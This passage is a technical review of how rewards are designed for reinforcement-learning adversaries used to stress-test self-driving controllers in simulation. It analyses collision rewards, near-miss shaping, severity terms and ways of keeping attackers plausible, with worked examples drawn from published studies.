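*Sharpening the Spear* rewards the attacker only when it launches an attack that results in a collision. This rule is sensible, but it doesn't establish whether the attack caused the crash, since a car that was about to crash anyway may do so just after an attack. A stricter test would replay the same traffic without the attacker and give the reward only if the car then avoided a collision. This would roughly double the computation needed to simulate each crash.

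When the attacker drives its own vehicle, the designer also has to decide which vehicles should collide. In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Srinivasan, Paras and Bera give the attacker a reward of 1 if only the tested car collides, 0.5 if both cars do, −1 if only the attacker does, and 0 otherwise. They wanted an attacker that stays in its lane and makes the other car fail without crashing itself.

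Whether this works depends on how reliably the attacker can force the tested car into a third vehicle. Suppose the attacker can always ram the tested car and earn 0.5, while forcing it into a third vehicle earns 1 but succeeds with probability q. If a failed attempt earns 0, forcing the collision is better than ramming when q is above 50 per cent. If the attacker crashes alone whenever it fails, and earns −1 for doing so, its expected reward is q − (1 − q), and q has to be above 75 per cent. An attacker that is still learning is unlikely to succeed that often, so it may learn to ram instead. Lowering the reward for a shared crash from 0.5 to 0.1 would reduce the two thresholds to 10 and 55 per cent.

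The scheme also ignores fault. The attacker receives 0.5 whether it drives into the back of the tested car or makes the tested car drive into the back of it, although the first kind of collision reveals much less about the tested car's controller. A designer could give the reward only when the tested car strikes the other vehicle or fails to give way, but would still need to check separately whether the tested car could have avoided the crash.

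The scheme is hard to judge from its published results. Srinivasan and colleagues say that it caused many collisions, but they measure its effect as a fall in the controller's reward. That reward also depends on speed and keeping to the right-hand lane, so the fall does not show how often the car crashed.

Behzadan and Munir's *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicles* distinguishes three aims for an attacker that drives a vehicle. Here d is the distance between the two cars, and each c is 1 if the named car has the relevant collision and 0 otherwise.

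| Aim | Attacker's reward at each step |
|---|---|
| Hit the tested car | C × c − d |
| Make the tested car hit something else | C_tested × c_tested − d − C_attacker × c_attacker |
| Push the tested car onto a chosen path | −d − (distance of the tested car from that path) |

The experiments tested only direct collisions, with C set to 200, in the racing simulator TORCS. The attacker took an average of 51 seconds to hit a learned controller and 22 seconds to hit one that plans ahead with a model of the car's motion. The formula gives at most 200 per step, so if the best reported returns, 15,400 and 13,900, are sums of this reward, the attacker must have collected it for at least 70 steps. An attacker that earns 200 for every step of contact gains from pressing against the other car, so it is safer to give the reward once per collision or end the episode at the first contact.

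A reward for collisions can produce an attacker that causes fewer of them. In *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving Policies*, Sharif and Marijan trained two attackers to drive through a junction with two tested cars. Both attackers earned reward for progress, speed and leaving the road. One also earned 5 for a collision with a vehicle or any other object, and the published formula does not require the collision to involve a tested car.

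The attacker with the collision term produced average vehicle-collision rates of 0.19 and 0.10 for the two tested cars, while the attacker without it produced 0.55 and 0.40. The first crashes also came later with the collision term, after 60 and 28 seconds instead of about 14. These rates measure errors within an episode, not the share of episodes that ended in a crash. Sharif and Marijan note that some episodes with the collision-term attacker stopped early, which hid further collisions with roadside objects.

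This result is a counterexample to the idea that rewarding crashes is always the best way to cause them, but weak evidence for a general rule. Each attacker trained for only 101 episodes, and the collision-focused attacker's reward fluctuated throughout. The ranking might change with longer training or several runs.

### Adding terms for the attacker's own driving

An attacker that drives a car has to reach the tested car before it can cause a collision. In *Towards Safer Self-Driving Through Great PAIN (Physically Adversarial Intelligent Networks)*, Gupta, Coleman and Siegel start the attacker some distance ahead of the tested car, facing it. They reward the attacker for driving fast along the road towards the tested car, for getting closer to it and, most of all, for hitting it. They also reward progress towards the tested car's starting point, and penalize hitting anything else, straying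 far from the route and steering sharply.

Leaving out these three terms led the attacker to circle at top speed and block the road, even though none of them directly involves collisions. The remaining terms still rewarded closeness at every step, so an attacker blocking the other car's path could earn reward as that car approached. Gupta and colleagues do not give the weights of the terms, so readers cannot calculate how much of the attacker's reward came from circling and how much from the collisions that followed.

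With the full reward, the attacker hit a car driven by a controller trained without an attacker in 22 of 100 trials. It hit cars driven by two hardened controllers that it had trained against in 34 and 28 trials. These rates are far below those of the attacks on observations, but those attacks can make the car drive into traffic by falsifying the controller's information, while this attacker had to steer into a moving car using only a forward view.

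Extra reward terms therefore have drawbacks even when they work. Rewarding the attacker for driving well discourages risky manoeuvres, and a long reward function is hard to check for unintended behaviour. To rule out strange driving, the designer can restrict what the attacker can do instead of adding reward terms.

Changing the attacker's attitude to risk can also direct it towards accidents. Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019) do this in *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, using TORCS, where the controller and the attacker take turns at full control of one car. They think the attacker needs this much power to cause a catastrophe. Ma and colleagues, by contrast, only let their attacker add a small disturbance to the controller's commands.

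Each player has several estimates of the value Q of an action. It chooses actions by their average value, adjusted for how much the estimates vary:

controller's score = Q_P − λ_P Var(Q_P)

attacker's score = Q_A + λ_A Var(Q_A)

The controller avoids actions with uncertain results, and the attacker seeks them. Suppose the attacker has five estimates for each of two actions. All five are 5 for making the car brake. Four are 0 and one is 20 for steering it towards a wall, which gives an average of 4 and a variance of 64. An attacker that looks only at averages will choose braking. If it adds the variance multiplied by λ_A = 0.1, steering towards the wall scores 4 + 6.4 = 10.4 and braking still scores 5, so it will choose steering.

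This moves the attacker away from small, certain losses without an explicit collision term. The game is still zero-sum, but over a risk-adjusted return, if the attacker's estimates are the exact negatives of the controller's and the two λ are equal. The attacker may also seek out harmless situations that are merely unfamiliar, because estimates can vary widely where training has provided little experience.

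### Measuring near misses

A near miss gives the attacker feedback even without a collision. It may also be worth reporting, because a car that repeatedly avoids collisions by a few centimetres is probably not safe. Three common measures express the margin in seconds. Let x be the gap between the tested car and the vehicle ahead, v the tested car's speed and v_ahead the speed of the vehicle ahead.

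Headway is the time the tested car needs to cover the gap at its present speed:

headway = x / v

Time to collision is the time until contact if both vehicles keep their speeds:

time to collision = x / (v − v_ahead), if v > v_ahead

Post-encroachment time applies where paths cross. It is the time between one vehicle leaving the shared area and the other entering it:

post-encroachment time = t_enter − t_leave

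If the tested car is travelling at 20 m/s, 30 metres behind a car travelling at 14 m/s, its headway is 30/20 = 1.5 seconds and its time to collision is 30/(20 − 14) = 5 seconds. If its path instead meets a crossing vehicle's path 30 metres ahead, the tested car reaches that area after 1.5 seconds. If the crossing vehicle clears the area after 0.9 seconds, the post-encroachment time is 1.5 − 0.9 = 0.6 seconds.

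Time to collision and headway can give different estimates of how dangerous a situation is. If the car in front speeds up to 20 m/s, the gap stops closing and the time to collision becomes infinite. But the headway is still 1.5 seconds, so the tested car has the same limited time to react if the other brakes. An attacker rewarded for a low time to collision has to close the gap, while one rewarded for a short headway can earn its reward by driving steadily just ahead of the tested car.

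Post-encroachment time is the natural choice for the left turn, because the main danger comes from crossing traffic. It can't be measured until the second vehicle arrives, so it suits a reward at the end of an encounter better than one at every step, unless the simulator predicts the arrival times.

### A graded reward and its loophole

In *ARC*, the attacker drives the lead car and earns a reward for the inverse of the tested car's headway:

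r_adv = min(1/headway, 100)

The tested controller had learned from demonstrations to keep a headway of two seconds, which gives the attacker a reward of 0.5 per step. A headway of one second gives a reward of 1, and half a second gives 2. The cap stops the reward from growing without limit as the gap approaches zero.

The attacker can therefore learn from every step. If braking reduces the headway from 2 to 1.8 seconds, the attacker's reward rises from 0.50 to 0.56 even if the tested car then recovers. A graded reward should therefore speed up learning, but *ARC* does not show by how much because it includes no attacker trained only on collisions for comparison. The speedup it does report, of up to 20 times, comes from replacing the full simulator with a learned approximation.

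A crash ends the episode and stops the attacker's reward, which creates a loophole. The discount factor in *ARC* is 0.99, so a reward of 1 at every step of a long episode is worth about 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Keeping the tested car at a headway of h seconds is then worth about 100/h. A crash is worth at most 100, the capped reward for the final step, if we ignore the rewards collected during the approach. The attacker would therefore gain more from staying close than from crashing whenever it can hold the headway below one second.

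Staying close still yields more reward than crashing when the reward collected during the approach is counted. Suppose the attacker can either hold the headway at half a second or reduce it evenly to zero over ten steps and crash. Staying close yields about 198, and crashing yields about 143.

Kuutti and colleagues point out that an episode with a collision can have a much lower total reward than one without, so they plot the attacker's average reward per step, which is higher when the attacker succeeds. This makes the graph easier to interpret, but it doesn't change the discounted return that the attacker trains on.

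Their attackers still caused crashes, averaging 800 collisions over 2,500 training episodes against the original controller. One likely reason is that the controller kept returning to its two-second headway, where the attacker earns only about 50 for staying close. The loophole would matter more with a controller that tolerates short gaps, because the attacker would have less reason to crash it, even though such a controller may well be more dangerous.

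Behzadan and Munir's reward avoids the problem by penalizing distance. The attacker loses 2 points per step when it follows two metres from the tested car and gains 200 for hitting it, so it should crash into the car as soon as it can. But if the episode also ends when the attacker crashes alone, an attacker that cannot catch the tested car may do better to hit a wall and stop losing points. PAIN's penalty for hitting other objects would discourage this if it were large enough.

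### Guiding the attacker without changing its aim

Potential-based shaping keeps the feedback of a graded reward but removes the reward for staying close. The designer chooses a function Φ(s), the potential, that is higher in states nearer to a crash. At each step the attacker receives its collision reward and the change in potential:

r′_adv = r_adv + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode of T steps, the potential of each intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and these terms cancel. If G is the discounted return from collisions alone, the shaped return is

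G′ = G + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The designer sets Φ to zero at the end of every episode, which leaves G′ = G − Φ(s₀). The attacker cannot change the starting state, so shaping preserves the difference in return between any two policies that start from the same states, and the best policy for the shaped reward is also the best for the collision-only reward.

As an example, let Φ = 0.2/headway, with a cap for very short headways, and let γ = 0.99.

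| What happens in one step | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|
| Headway falls from 2 s to 1 s | 0.99 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.098 |
| Headway stays at 1 s | 0.99 × 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.002 |
| Headway returns from 1 s to 2 s | 0.99 × 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.101 |
| The car crashes from a headway of 0.5 s | 1 + 0 − 0.4 = 0.6 |

The attacker earns a reward for closing in, gains nothing more by staying close, and loses that reward when the gap opens again. The crash appears to earn less than 1 only because the attacker already received part of its reward on the approach.

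Φ must be zero when an episode ends, whether the episode runs out of time or the simulator stops it for another reason, such as the attacker leaving the road. If an episode runs out of time at a headway of half a second and the designer leaves Φ at 0.4, the attacker keeps a reward for a near miss.

Potential-based shaping also largely answers Knox and colleagues' objection that a reward should measure outcomes and not methods, because over a whole episode only the outcomes affect which policy is best. But this guarantee applies to the best possible policy, which an attacker with limited training may not reach. A potential based on headway will lead the attacker towards rear-end collisions first and may keep it from learning that the controller is worse at handling a car that approaches from the side.

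When the tester also wants to find near misses, they belong in the attacker's actual objective. It is probably safest to reward a near miss once per encounter, and by less than a crash. Suppose that a crash earns 1 and that an encounter without contact earns 0.2 if the time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds. An attempted crash that succeeds with probability q and otherwise ends in a near miss has an expected reward of q + 0.2(1 − q), which is never less than the 0.2 for a deliberate near miss. Aiming for a near miss is better for the attacker only if attempted crashes often fail to produce even a near miss.

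### When to reward severity

All the collision terms so far give the same reward for a scrape at walking pace and a crash at motorway speed. This is reasonable if any contact counts as a failure, but it can lead the attacker to concentrate on minor collisions. Suppose the attacker can cause an impact at 2 m/s in 90 per cent of attempts or one at 12 m/s in 20 per cent. With a reward of 1 for any contact, the expected reward is 0.9 for the slower impact and 0.2 for the faster one.

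The energy of an impact rises with the square of its speed, so a designer might instead set the reward to the square of the impact speed. The expected rewards are then 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 for the minor collision and 0.2 × 144 = 28.8 for the serious one, so the attacker should seek the serious one. Combining a fixed reward for any collision with a speed term can easily leave the minor collision preferable. With a reward of 1 + (speed/10)², for example, the expected rewards are 0.94 for the minor collision and 0.49 for the serious one.

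Rewarding severity is most useful once collisions are common. In the left turn, attackers already cause collisions with the controllers in about nine out of ten episodes, so comparing collision rates again would reveal little, but impact speed could show which controller fails more dangerously. When collisions are rare, it makes more sense for the attacker to learn to cause them first. A severity term would give it occasional large rewards and otherwise small ones, which makes learning less stable.

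Existing work mostly measures severity after training. Behzadan and Munir suggest recording the damage to each vehicle. They treat damage to the tested car as a sign of greater risk, and damage to the attacker's car as something that might deter a real attacker. In PAIN, Gupta and colleagues evaluate their controllers using the simulator's measure of each collision's intensity. They say the attacker aims to maximize the peak acceleration from a crash, but its reward for a hit does not depend on the force. The attacker also earns a reward for speed while driving, whether or not it hits anything.

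Rewarding the attacker for speed at the moment of impact would be closer to that aim, but an attacker that drives a vehicle can make a crash more severe just by going faster. If a tested car doing 5 m/s collides head-on with an attacker doing 25 m/s, the impact speed is 30 m/s, most of which the controller did nothing to cause. If the purpose is to learn about the controller, the severity term could use the tested car's own speed at contact, here 5 m/s. The full impact speed better measures the harm to the people inside, and a tester can record it without rewarding the attacker for it.

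## Keeping the attacker's behaviour plausible

A collision reward does not depend on how the attacker causes the crash. An attacker that drives another car can get the reward by ramming, driving on the wrong side of the road or stopping dead on a motorway. An attacker that falsifies observations can make a pedestrian appear to jump three metres sideways between two readings, which an ordinary sensor fault would almost never cause. Extreme behaviour leaves the controller little time to react, so it tends to cause collisions more often than realistic behaviour does.

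Suppose ramming causes a crash in 95 per cent of attempts and a careless lane change does so in 10 per cent. If the attacker receives a reward of 1 per crash, its expected reward is 0.95 for ramming and 0.10 for the lane change, so it should learn to ram. The tester would probably learn more from the lane change, because real drivers make that mistake and a good controller can often cope with it.

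Trained attackers can behave implausibly. Wachi (2019), in *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained cars to make a rule-based driver fail. When a single attacking car was rewarded only for those failures, it and the rule-based driver each failed in 98 per cent of test episodes. Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, describe attackers whose cars spin in place or make impossible turns to reach the tested car.

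A simulator can forbid impossible behaviour, such as driving through a building. But ramming is possible, and people occasionally drive on the wrong side of the road, so the designer has to decide how much weight to give rare behaviour. Designers have tried rewarding the attacker for restraint, giving it its own trip to complete, penalising it for improbable actions and keeping its behaviour close to recorded traffic.

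### A reward for holding back

Ma and colleagues made an early attempt to restrain the attacker by adding a bonus, r_c, to its reward, which became −r + r_c. At each step, the attacker earned r_a = 3 points if its acceleration disturbance was below the 20 per cent limit, and another 3 if its steering disturbance was below it. They tried several values of r_a, and 3 worked best.

The bonus encourages gentler disturbances, even though a disturbance at 99 per cent of the limit still earns it in full, because the attacker draws each disturbance at random from a bell curve and learns where to centre the curve. Suppose the curve has a standard deviation of 0.3 times the limit. If its centre is at 0.9 of the limit, 37 per cent of the disturbances reach the limit and the average bonus is 1.9. If its centre is at 0.4, only 2 per cent reach it and the average bonus is 2.9. An attacker that learned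 a much narrower curve could stay just below the limit and keep nearly all the bonus.

Ma and colleagues wanted an attacker that causes failures with as little disturbance as possible, but their formula seems to reward it most for keeping the car on the road and making it drive badly. The controller can earn at most 3.5 points per step, so an attacker that keeps both disturbances below the limit earns at least 6 − 3.5 = 2.5 per step, even if the car drives perfectly. Forcing the car off the road earns the attacker at most 5 + 6 = 11 points, once, and ends the episode. Ignoring discounting, it therefore earns more than carrying on only in the last four steps, or the last fifth of a second of a ten-second drive.

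That may help harden the controller, since it gets long episodes to learn from. But it also means the experiment tests restraint and provides weak evidence about attackers that seek collisions.

### Practising against an average opponent

Ma and colleagues trained with each reward in two ways. One was the alternating loop of Pinto and colleagues, which can cycle because each player adapts to the other's latest policy. For example, if the attacker pushes the car to the left, the controller learns to steer right. The attacker then switches to pushing right, the controller learns to steer left, and each may forget what it learned before.

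Fictitious self-play reduces this problem by training each player against the opponent's average behaviour over training so far. In the example, the controller would face a mixture of left and right pushes and would have to handle both. The neural version gives each player two networks. One learns the best response to the opponent's average behaviour, and the other learns to imitate the player's own average behaviour from a stored sample of its past actions. In two-player zero-sum games, this kind of averaging is guaranteed in theory to approach an equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing its policy alone.

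The experiment compared a baseline policy trained without disturbances with four others, one for each combination of reward (zero-sum or with the bonus) and training method (alternating or fictitious self-play). Training times were roughly equal. Each policy then drove 500 test episodes, and Ma and colleagues recorded how often the car left the road and its average reward, excluding the penalty for leaving the road.

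They first drew random disturbances from a distribution that often produces extreme values. The policy trained with both the bonus and fictitious self-play never left the road. The baseline was almost as safe, but its reward fell faster as the disturbances became more extreme. They then trained a new attacker against each finished controller. The baseline did well at first but got worse quickly as this attacker learned. The policy with both changes never left the road and kept an average reward of about 400 out of a possible 700 or so.

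Two further tests used a car that differed from the one in training. One limited how far the steering could change in a single step, and the other varied the distance between the axles. Many of the adversarially trained policies were no better than the baseline, and some were less safe. Only the combination of the bonus and fictitious self-play improved safety with little loss of reward. Across all the tests, most of the robust methods did worse than the baseline on both safety and reward.

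Adversarial training can easily make a controller worse, and neither the bonus nor the averaging was enough on its own. The evidence for combining them is encouraging but limited, because Ma and colleagues trained only one network per method, and 500 episodes without a crash are compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 0.6 per cent.

### How an attacker can be both too strong and too mild

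Ma and colleagues blame the poor results on attackers that became too strong for the controller to recover from. Some controllers failed so badly early in training that their performance stayed low. Fan and colleagues make a seemingly opposite complaint, that zero-sum attackers are too mild because they stop at minor failures.

Both can be right, because strength is how hard the attacker pushes and mildness describes the outcome it seeks. An attacker that applies its full four degrees of steering at every step to hold the car ten centimetres off centre uses its full strength to cause a trivial failure. A zero-sum reward encourages this if the offset greatly reduces the controller's reward, as it does in this lane-changing task.

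The same attacker can also be too strong at the start of the controller's training and too mild at the end. A new controller that can barely stay in its lane may leave the road under almost any push. Once it has learned to correct its steering, the same push may shift it only slightly.

The two complaints need separate remedies. Smaller disturbances give a weak controller a chance to learn, but they do not make the attacker seek collisions. Replacing −r with a collision reward does, but because the attacker remains just as strong, this change could make early training worse.

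### Giving the attacker a journey of its own

Real drivers want to get somewhere, and most of them lose out if they crash. Wachi's method, FailMaker, gives the attacker a similar stake:

r_adv = r_own + w × r_fail

r_own is the attacker's reward for its own driving, r_fail is its reward for the tested driver's failures, and w sets the balance between them. In the driving experiment, r_own depends on speed and on staying close to a reference path, so an attacker that rams the tested car usually loses the rest of r_own.

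Suppose that ramming always works but loses own reward worth P, while provoking a mistake without contact works with probability q and keeps P. If a failure earns w, ramming returns w and the subtler attack returns qw + P. The subtler attack is better when

P > (1 − q)w

If it works 30 per cent of the time and w is 1, the attacker's own journey has to be worth more than 0.7. If the designer sets w too high, the attacker will go back to ramming.

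Adding the two rewards together was not enough in practice. FailMaker also divides the reward for a failure among the time steps of the episode, giving most of it to the steps when the attacker was close to the tested car. It stores successes and failures separately and trains on a fixed share of each, because failures are rare at first. When there are several attackers, it replays the episode with only some of them present to identify which ones contributed to the failure.

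Wachi tested the method in the driving simulator AirSim, on a one-way, two-lane road. The rule-based driver followed a reference path and kept its distance from nearby cars. The table shows the results with one attacking car over 1,000 episodes.

| Attacker's training | Tested driver fails | Attacker's own car fails |
|---|---|---|
| Own driving reward only | 3.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward for failures only | 98.0% | 98.0% |
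| Both rewards | 5.4% | 1.9% |
| Both, with the failure reward divided among time steps | 42.3% | 1.8% |
| Full FailMaker | 78.1% | 2.8% |

With both rewards but none of the additions, the attacker was barely more dangerous than a car that wasn't attacking. The full method made the tested driver fail about 20 percentage points less often than the pure attacker did, but its own car failed about as often as a harmless one. In one episode, the attacker made the tested driver hit a rock without touching anything itself.

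The size of these gains is uncertain. Adding only the step that identifies contributors raised the failure rate from 42.3 to 65.6 per cent, even though with a single attacker there is nobody else to rule out, so results probably vary a good deal between training runs. Wachi's attackers aimed to make the tested driver arrive very late as well as crash, so some of the failures may be stalls. An attacker can also drive very strangely without failing, so a low failure rate for its own car is only a rough sign of natural driving.

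### Selfish drivers

A simulation can also produce dangerous situations without hostile drivers. *Modelling Competitive Behaviors in Autonomous Driving Under Generative World Model* (Qiao, Quan and colleagues, 2024) simulates several drivers who each want to reach their destination as quickly as possible. No driver receives a reward for a crash. Dangerous situations arise because the drivers compete for the same space.

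This is a general-sum game, and its solution is a coarse correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, the drivers' policies can depend on one another, and no driver can gain by committing in advance to a different policy while the others keep to theirs. For example, suppose two drivers meet at a traffic light. A driver who goes alone gains 1, a driver who waits gains 0, and both lose 10 if they go together. If the light lets each driver go half the time while the other waits, each averages 0.5. A driver who ignored the light and always went would gain 1 half the time and lose 10 the other half, averaging −4.5. A driver who always waited would get 0, so neither driver gains by ignoring the light.

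To keep the driving realistic, Qiao and colleagues first train a model to imitate recorded human drivers. It supplies a limited set of candidate actions, and each simulated driver's objective then includes a penalty for departing from the imitation:

expected reward − η × D(π, π_human)

D measures how far the driver's policy π is from the imitated policy π_human, and η sets the strength of the penalty. A larger η should make the drivers more humanlike but less competitive. A further penalty discourages large changes from one round of training to the next.

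Qiao and colleagues tried the method on four kinds of scene from the Argoverse 2 dataset, including wrong-way driving and merging at a T-junction. It came closer to equilibrium than the methods they compared it with. The simulated drivers hogged lanes and merged aggressively, which caused congestion. This behaviour is plausible for selfish drivers, but it may delay a tested car more often than it causes a crash. They measured distance from equilibrium and reward but not collisions, so it is unclear how useful the method would be for finding crashes. They also acknowledge that their simulated drivers do not cooperate, although real drivers often do when merging.

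### Dangerous for a few seconds

*Encoding Defensive Driving as a Dynamic Nash Game* (Chiu, Fridovich-Keil and Tomlin, 2020) limits how long other drivers are hostile. These drivers are part of a controller's planning model, not trained attackers. The controller plans its route by assuming that they are distracted and dangerous until a time T_adv and cooperative afterwards. During the dangerous phase, each driver tries to reduce the distance to the controller's car. In the cooperative phase, each driver is penalised for coming too close.

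Zero-sum planning assumes that the other driver is hostile throughout, so the car has to avoid everything that driver could do. In ordinary traffic, this leads to extremely cautious driving. The car has more options if it instead assumes that the other driver is distracted and will look up again after a second or two.

In one simulation, the controller's car meets an oncoming car on a two-lane road and plans 15 seconds ahead. With T_adv = 0, it stays in its lane and relies on the other driver to cooperate. With T_adv = 5 seconds, it moves outwards. This small change is enough because it delays any possible collision until after the other driver is cooperative again. At a junction with another car and a pedestrian, a dangerous phase of just one second makes the car swerve to the right.

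Chiu and colleagues show plans for these two situations and compare different values of T_adv. They do not report collision rates or run a zero-sum planner on the same scenes, so their claim of less conservative behaviour rests mostly on the method's design.

The idea would also apply to a trained attacker, which could earn reward for endangering the tested car during a short window and for driving normally afterwards. An attack budget is similar but lets the attacker spread its interventions over the episode. Neither limits how extreme each action is, so the attacker can still make an absurd swerve within one second.

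### Charging for improbable actions

Adaptive stress testing makes implausibility itself costly. In Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, the goal is to find the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. The tester needs a model that gives the probability P(a) of each disturbance a in the current situation. Leaving out optional terms that guide the search, the attacker receives

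- 0 when the failure occurs,
- log P(a) at each step before that,
- a large penalty, −K, if the episode runs out of time without a failure.

The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Since each step's reward is the logarithm of its probability, the rewards add up to the logarithm of the path's probability. Among paths that end in failure, the most likely one therefore scores highest.

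For example, suppose two paths end with the car hitting a pedestrian after five disturbances. On the violent path, the pedestrian walks normally for four steps and then leaps in front of the car. On the mild path, the pedestrian walks a little faster than usual and the sensor readings are slightly wrong throughout.

| Path | Probability of each disturbance | Probability of the path | Attacker's total reward |
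|---|---|---|---|
| Violent | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.0001 | 0.000066 | 4 × (−0.105) − 9.21 = −9.63 |
| Mild | 0.3 at all five steps | 0.00243 | 5 × (−1.204) = −6.02 |

The mild path is about 37 times as likely as the other and earns a higher reward. Before discounting, a collision-only reward would be 1 for either path.

The penalty K keeps the attacker looking for failures. If the pedestrian walks normally, with a probability of 0.9 at each step, the logarithms add up to only −0.53. Without a penalty, this uneventful path would score better than either crash. K has to exceed about 5.5 for the mild crash to score better than this path, and 9.1 for the violent one. In practice, testers choose a very large K, so that even a highly improbable crash scores better than none. When no plausible failure exists, the attacker will then look for an implausible one, and the tester can judge from its probability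 how seriously to take it.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at about 11 m/s. The attacker controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of their position and speed, so it could look for crashes caused by pedestrians' movements, sensor errors or both.

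They used the Mahalanobis distance M instead of exact probabilities. For a single quantity, M is the number of standard deviations from the expected value. Their reward at each step was −log(1 + M). Taken as written, this reward can favour the less likely path. One disturbance of nine standard deviations gets a penalty of log 10, or 2.3, while four disturbances of one standard deviation get a total penalty of 4 × log 2, or 2.8. Under the bell-curve model they assumed, the single large disturbance is far less likely than the four small ones. The 2020 formulation uses M itself as the penalty for the same task, which gives 9 and 4, so the less likely path gets the larger penalty.

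The crashes they found also show how much the definition of failure matters. In two of the three scenarios, a pedestrian was to blame, for example by walking towards the car, and the crash did not show how to improve the car. In the third, a pedestrian who started four metres from the middle of the nearer lane had to do almost nothing unusual to be hit, because the car did not react to people until they stepped into the road and then had too little time to stop. This crash had by far the best score, and the obvious fix was to make the car monitor the area beyond the kerb. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues suggest counting only collisions for which the car is responsible, although that requires a formal definition of blame.

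The results also depend on how realistic the probability model is. The model assumes that pedestrians on average keep walking at the same speed and in the same direction, whatever the approaching car does, but many real pedestrians would stop. A likely path can also lead to a crash that the car cannot prevent. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports that the method tends to find such crashes in practice.

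### What plausibility costs in collisions

Recent methods learn what is plausible from recorded traffic. In the method of Nie and colleagues, called SAGE, a neural network trained on recordings proposes several paths for an attacking car. Further training teaches it to favour any path that respects the road map over any path that doesn't. Among the paths that do, it favours those with the highest value of

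w × danger to the tested car − (1 − w) × realism penalty

The training produces two networks, one that behaves more dangerously and one that behaves more realistically. Blending their parameters gives intermediate attackers, so a tester can adjust the balance between danger and realism without retraining.

Nie and colleagues tested SAGE on scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded traffic. The car under attack either replayed its recorded path, unable to react, or used a controller trained by reinforcement learning. They compared SAGE with several other methods, including CAT, which takes the paths a motion model predicts and picks those most likely to cause a collision.

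| Attacker | Successful attacks, replayed car | Behaviour penalty | Successful attacks, learned controller | Behaviour penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | 94.9% | 8.94 | 30.3% | 8.19 |
| SAGE, w = 1 | 76.2% | 1.43 | 28.4% | 1.47 |
| SAGE, w = 0.5 | 50.4% | 0.48 | 13.7% | 0.50 |
| SAGE, w = 0 | 16.3% | 0.33 | 11.2% | 0.33 |

The most aggressive version of SAGE succeeded 19 percentage points less often than CAT against the replayed car, but only 2 points less often against the learned controller. Keeping the attacker plausible therefore seems to reduce its success much less when the tested car can react, which is the case that matters for testing a controller.

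Making the attacker still more realistic made it much less successful. Reducing w from 1 to 0.5 cut the behaviour penalty by two thirds but halved the number of successful attacks on the learned controller. Against the replayed car, reducing w from 0.5 to 0 lowered the success rate by another 34 points and improved behaviour only slightly. A tester would probably do best with w in the upper half of its range.

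An attacker can succeed with impossible movements if the simulator allows them. A rule-based attacker succeeded against the learned controller in 65.6 per cent of attempts, more than twice as often as CAT or SAGE. But its penalty for unrealistic motion was about 114, compared with 2.5 for the aggressive version of SAGE.

SAGE treats the road map as a strict condition. This matters because an attacker that loses only 2 points for leaving the road but gains 5 for a crash will leave the road whenever that is the surest way to crash. When Nie and colleagues removed the map condition, the attacker learned to take shortcuts off the road. A weighted penalty helped, but the strict condition worked better and kept nearly 90 per cent of the paths on the map. This suggests using strict limits for impossible behaviour and penalties for behaviour that is merely rare.

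An attacker's plausibility also seems to affect how the controller trained against it drives. In tests against SAGE's aggressive attacker, controllers trained against the rule-based attacker averaged 6.0 m/s and those trained against CAT averaged 6.9 m/s. Controllers trained with SAGE averaged 9.0 m/s and had the lowest collision rate, but the tests used SAGE's own scenarios, and its training also introduced danger gradually. The lower speeds of the other controllers are consistent with the concern that training against unrealistic attackers makes controllers too cautious.

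Newer methods give the attacker more freedom over where it starts and how it responds. *Adv-BMT* (2025) inserts a new car into a recorded scene instead of altering the path of one already there. It caused collisions more often than the methods it was compared with, but the attacking car's speeds and accelerations were slightly less realistic. *CrashDiffuser* (2026) plans two seconds ahead and revises the attacker's path every second, so the attacker can respond if the tested car dodges. However, its example collisions came from running CAT on recorded scenes, so it may reproduce some of CAT's unnatural behaviour.

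### Measuring plausibility

A single realism score can be misleading. SAGE is trained to lower a realism penalty and the methods it is compared with are not, which gives it an advantage on similar scores. Nie and colleagues also measured how far the attackers' speeds differed from those in the recordings. The aggressive version of SAGE scored 8.1 and CAT scored 7.2, so SAGE was slightly further from real traffic. They see this as a sign that SAGE finds rare but coherent behaviour, but it could also mean that its cars drive at odd speeds.

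Separate counts are easier to interpret. *AnchorDrive* (2026), which uses drone recordings of motorways, reports how often the attacker, the tested car and the surrounding cars each leave the road. It also counts collisions other than the intended one, such as those between two surrounding cars, and compares the generated paths with real ones. Only the comparison with real paths would flag a car that brakes to a halt on an empty motorway, because that car neither leaves the road nor causes an unintended collision.

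Recorded traffic contains very few crashes, so penalising an attacker for departing from it also discourages the mistakes that lead to real ones. *RCG* (2025) tries to avoid this by using data from real crashes to choose the attacker's behaviour. The attacker could then run a red light or drift across the centre line, as people who cause accidents do, but would still have no reason to spin in place.

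## Leaving out collisions that no controller could avoid

A plausible attack can still be useless as a test. Real drivers sometimes cut in so close ahead of a faster car that it cannot avoid hitting them. Such a crash reveals no fault in the controller, because a perfect controller would have crashed too.

Unavoidable collisions are also of little use in training. Algorithms such as PPO make actions more likely when they raise the expected return. If every action leads to a crash with penalty C, the expected return is always −C, so no action is better than another. The controller can still learn to avoid situations where the attack might happen, but if it might happen on any busy road, that means driving slowly or not at all. *From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason why training against collision-seeking attackers can make a controller overly cautious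 or fail altogether.

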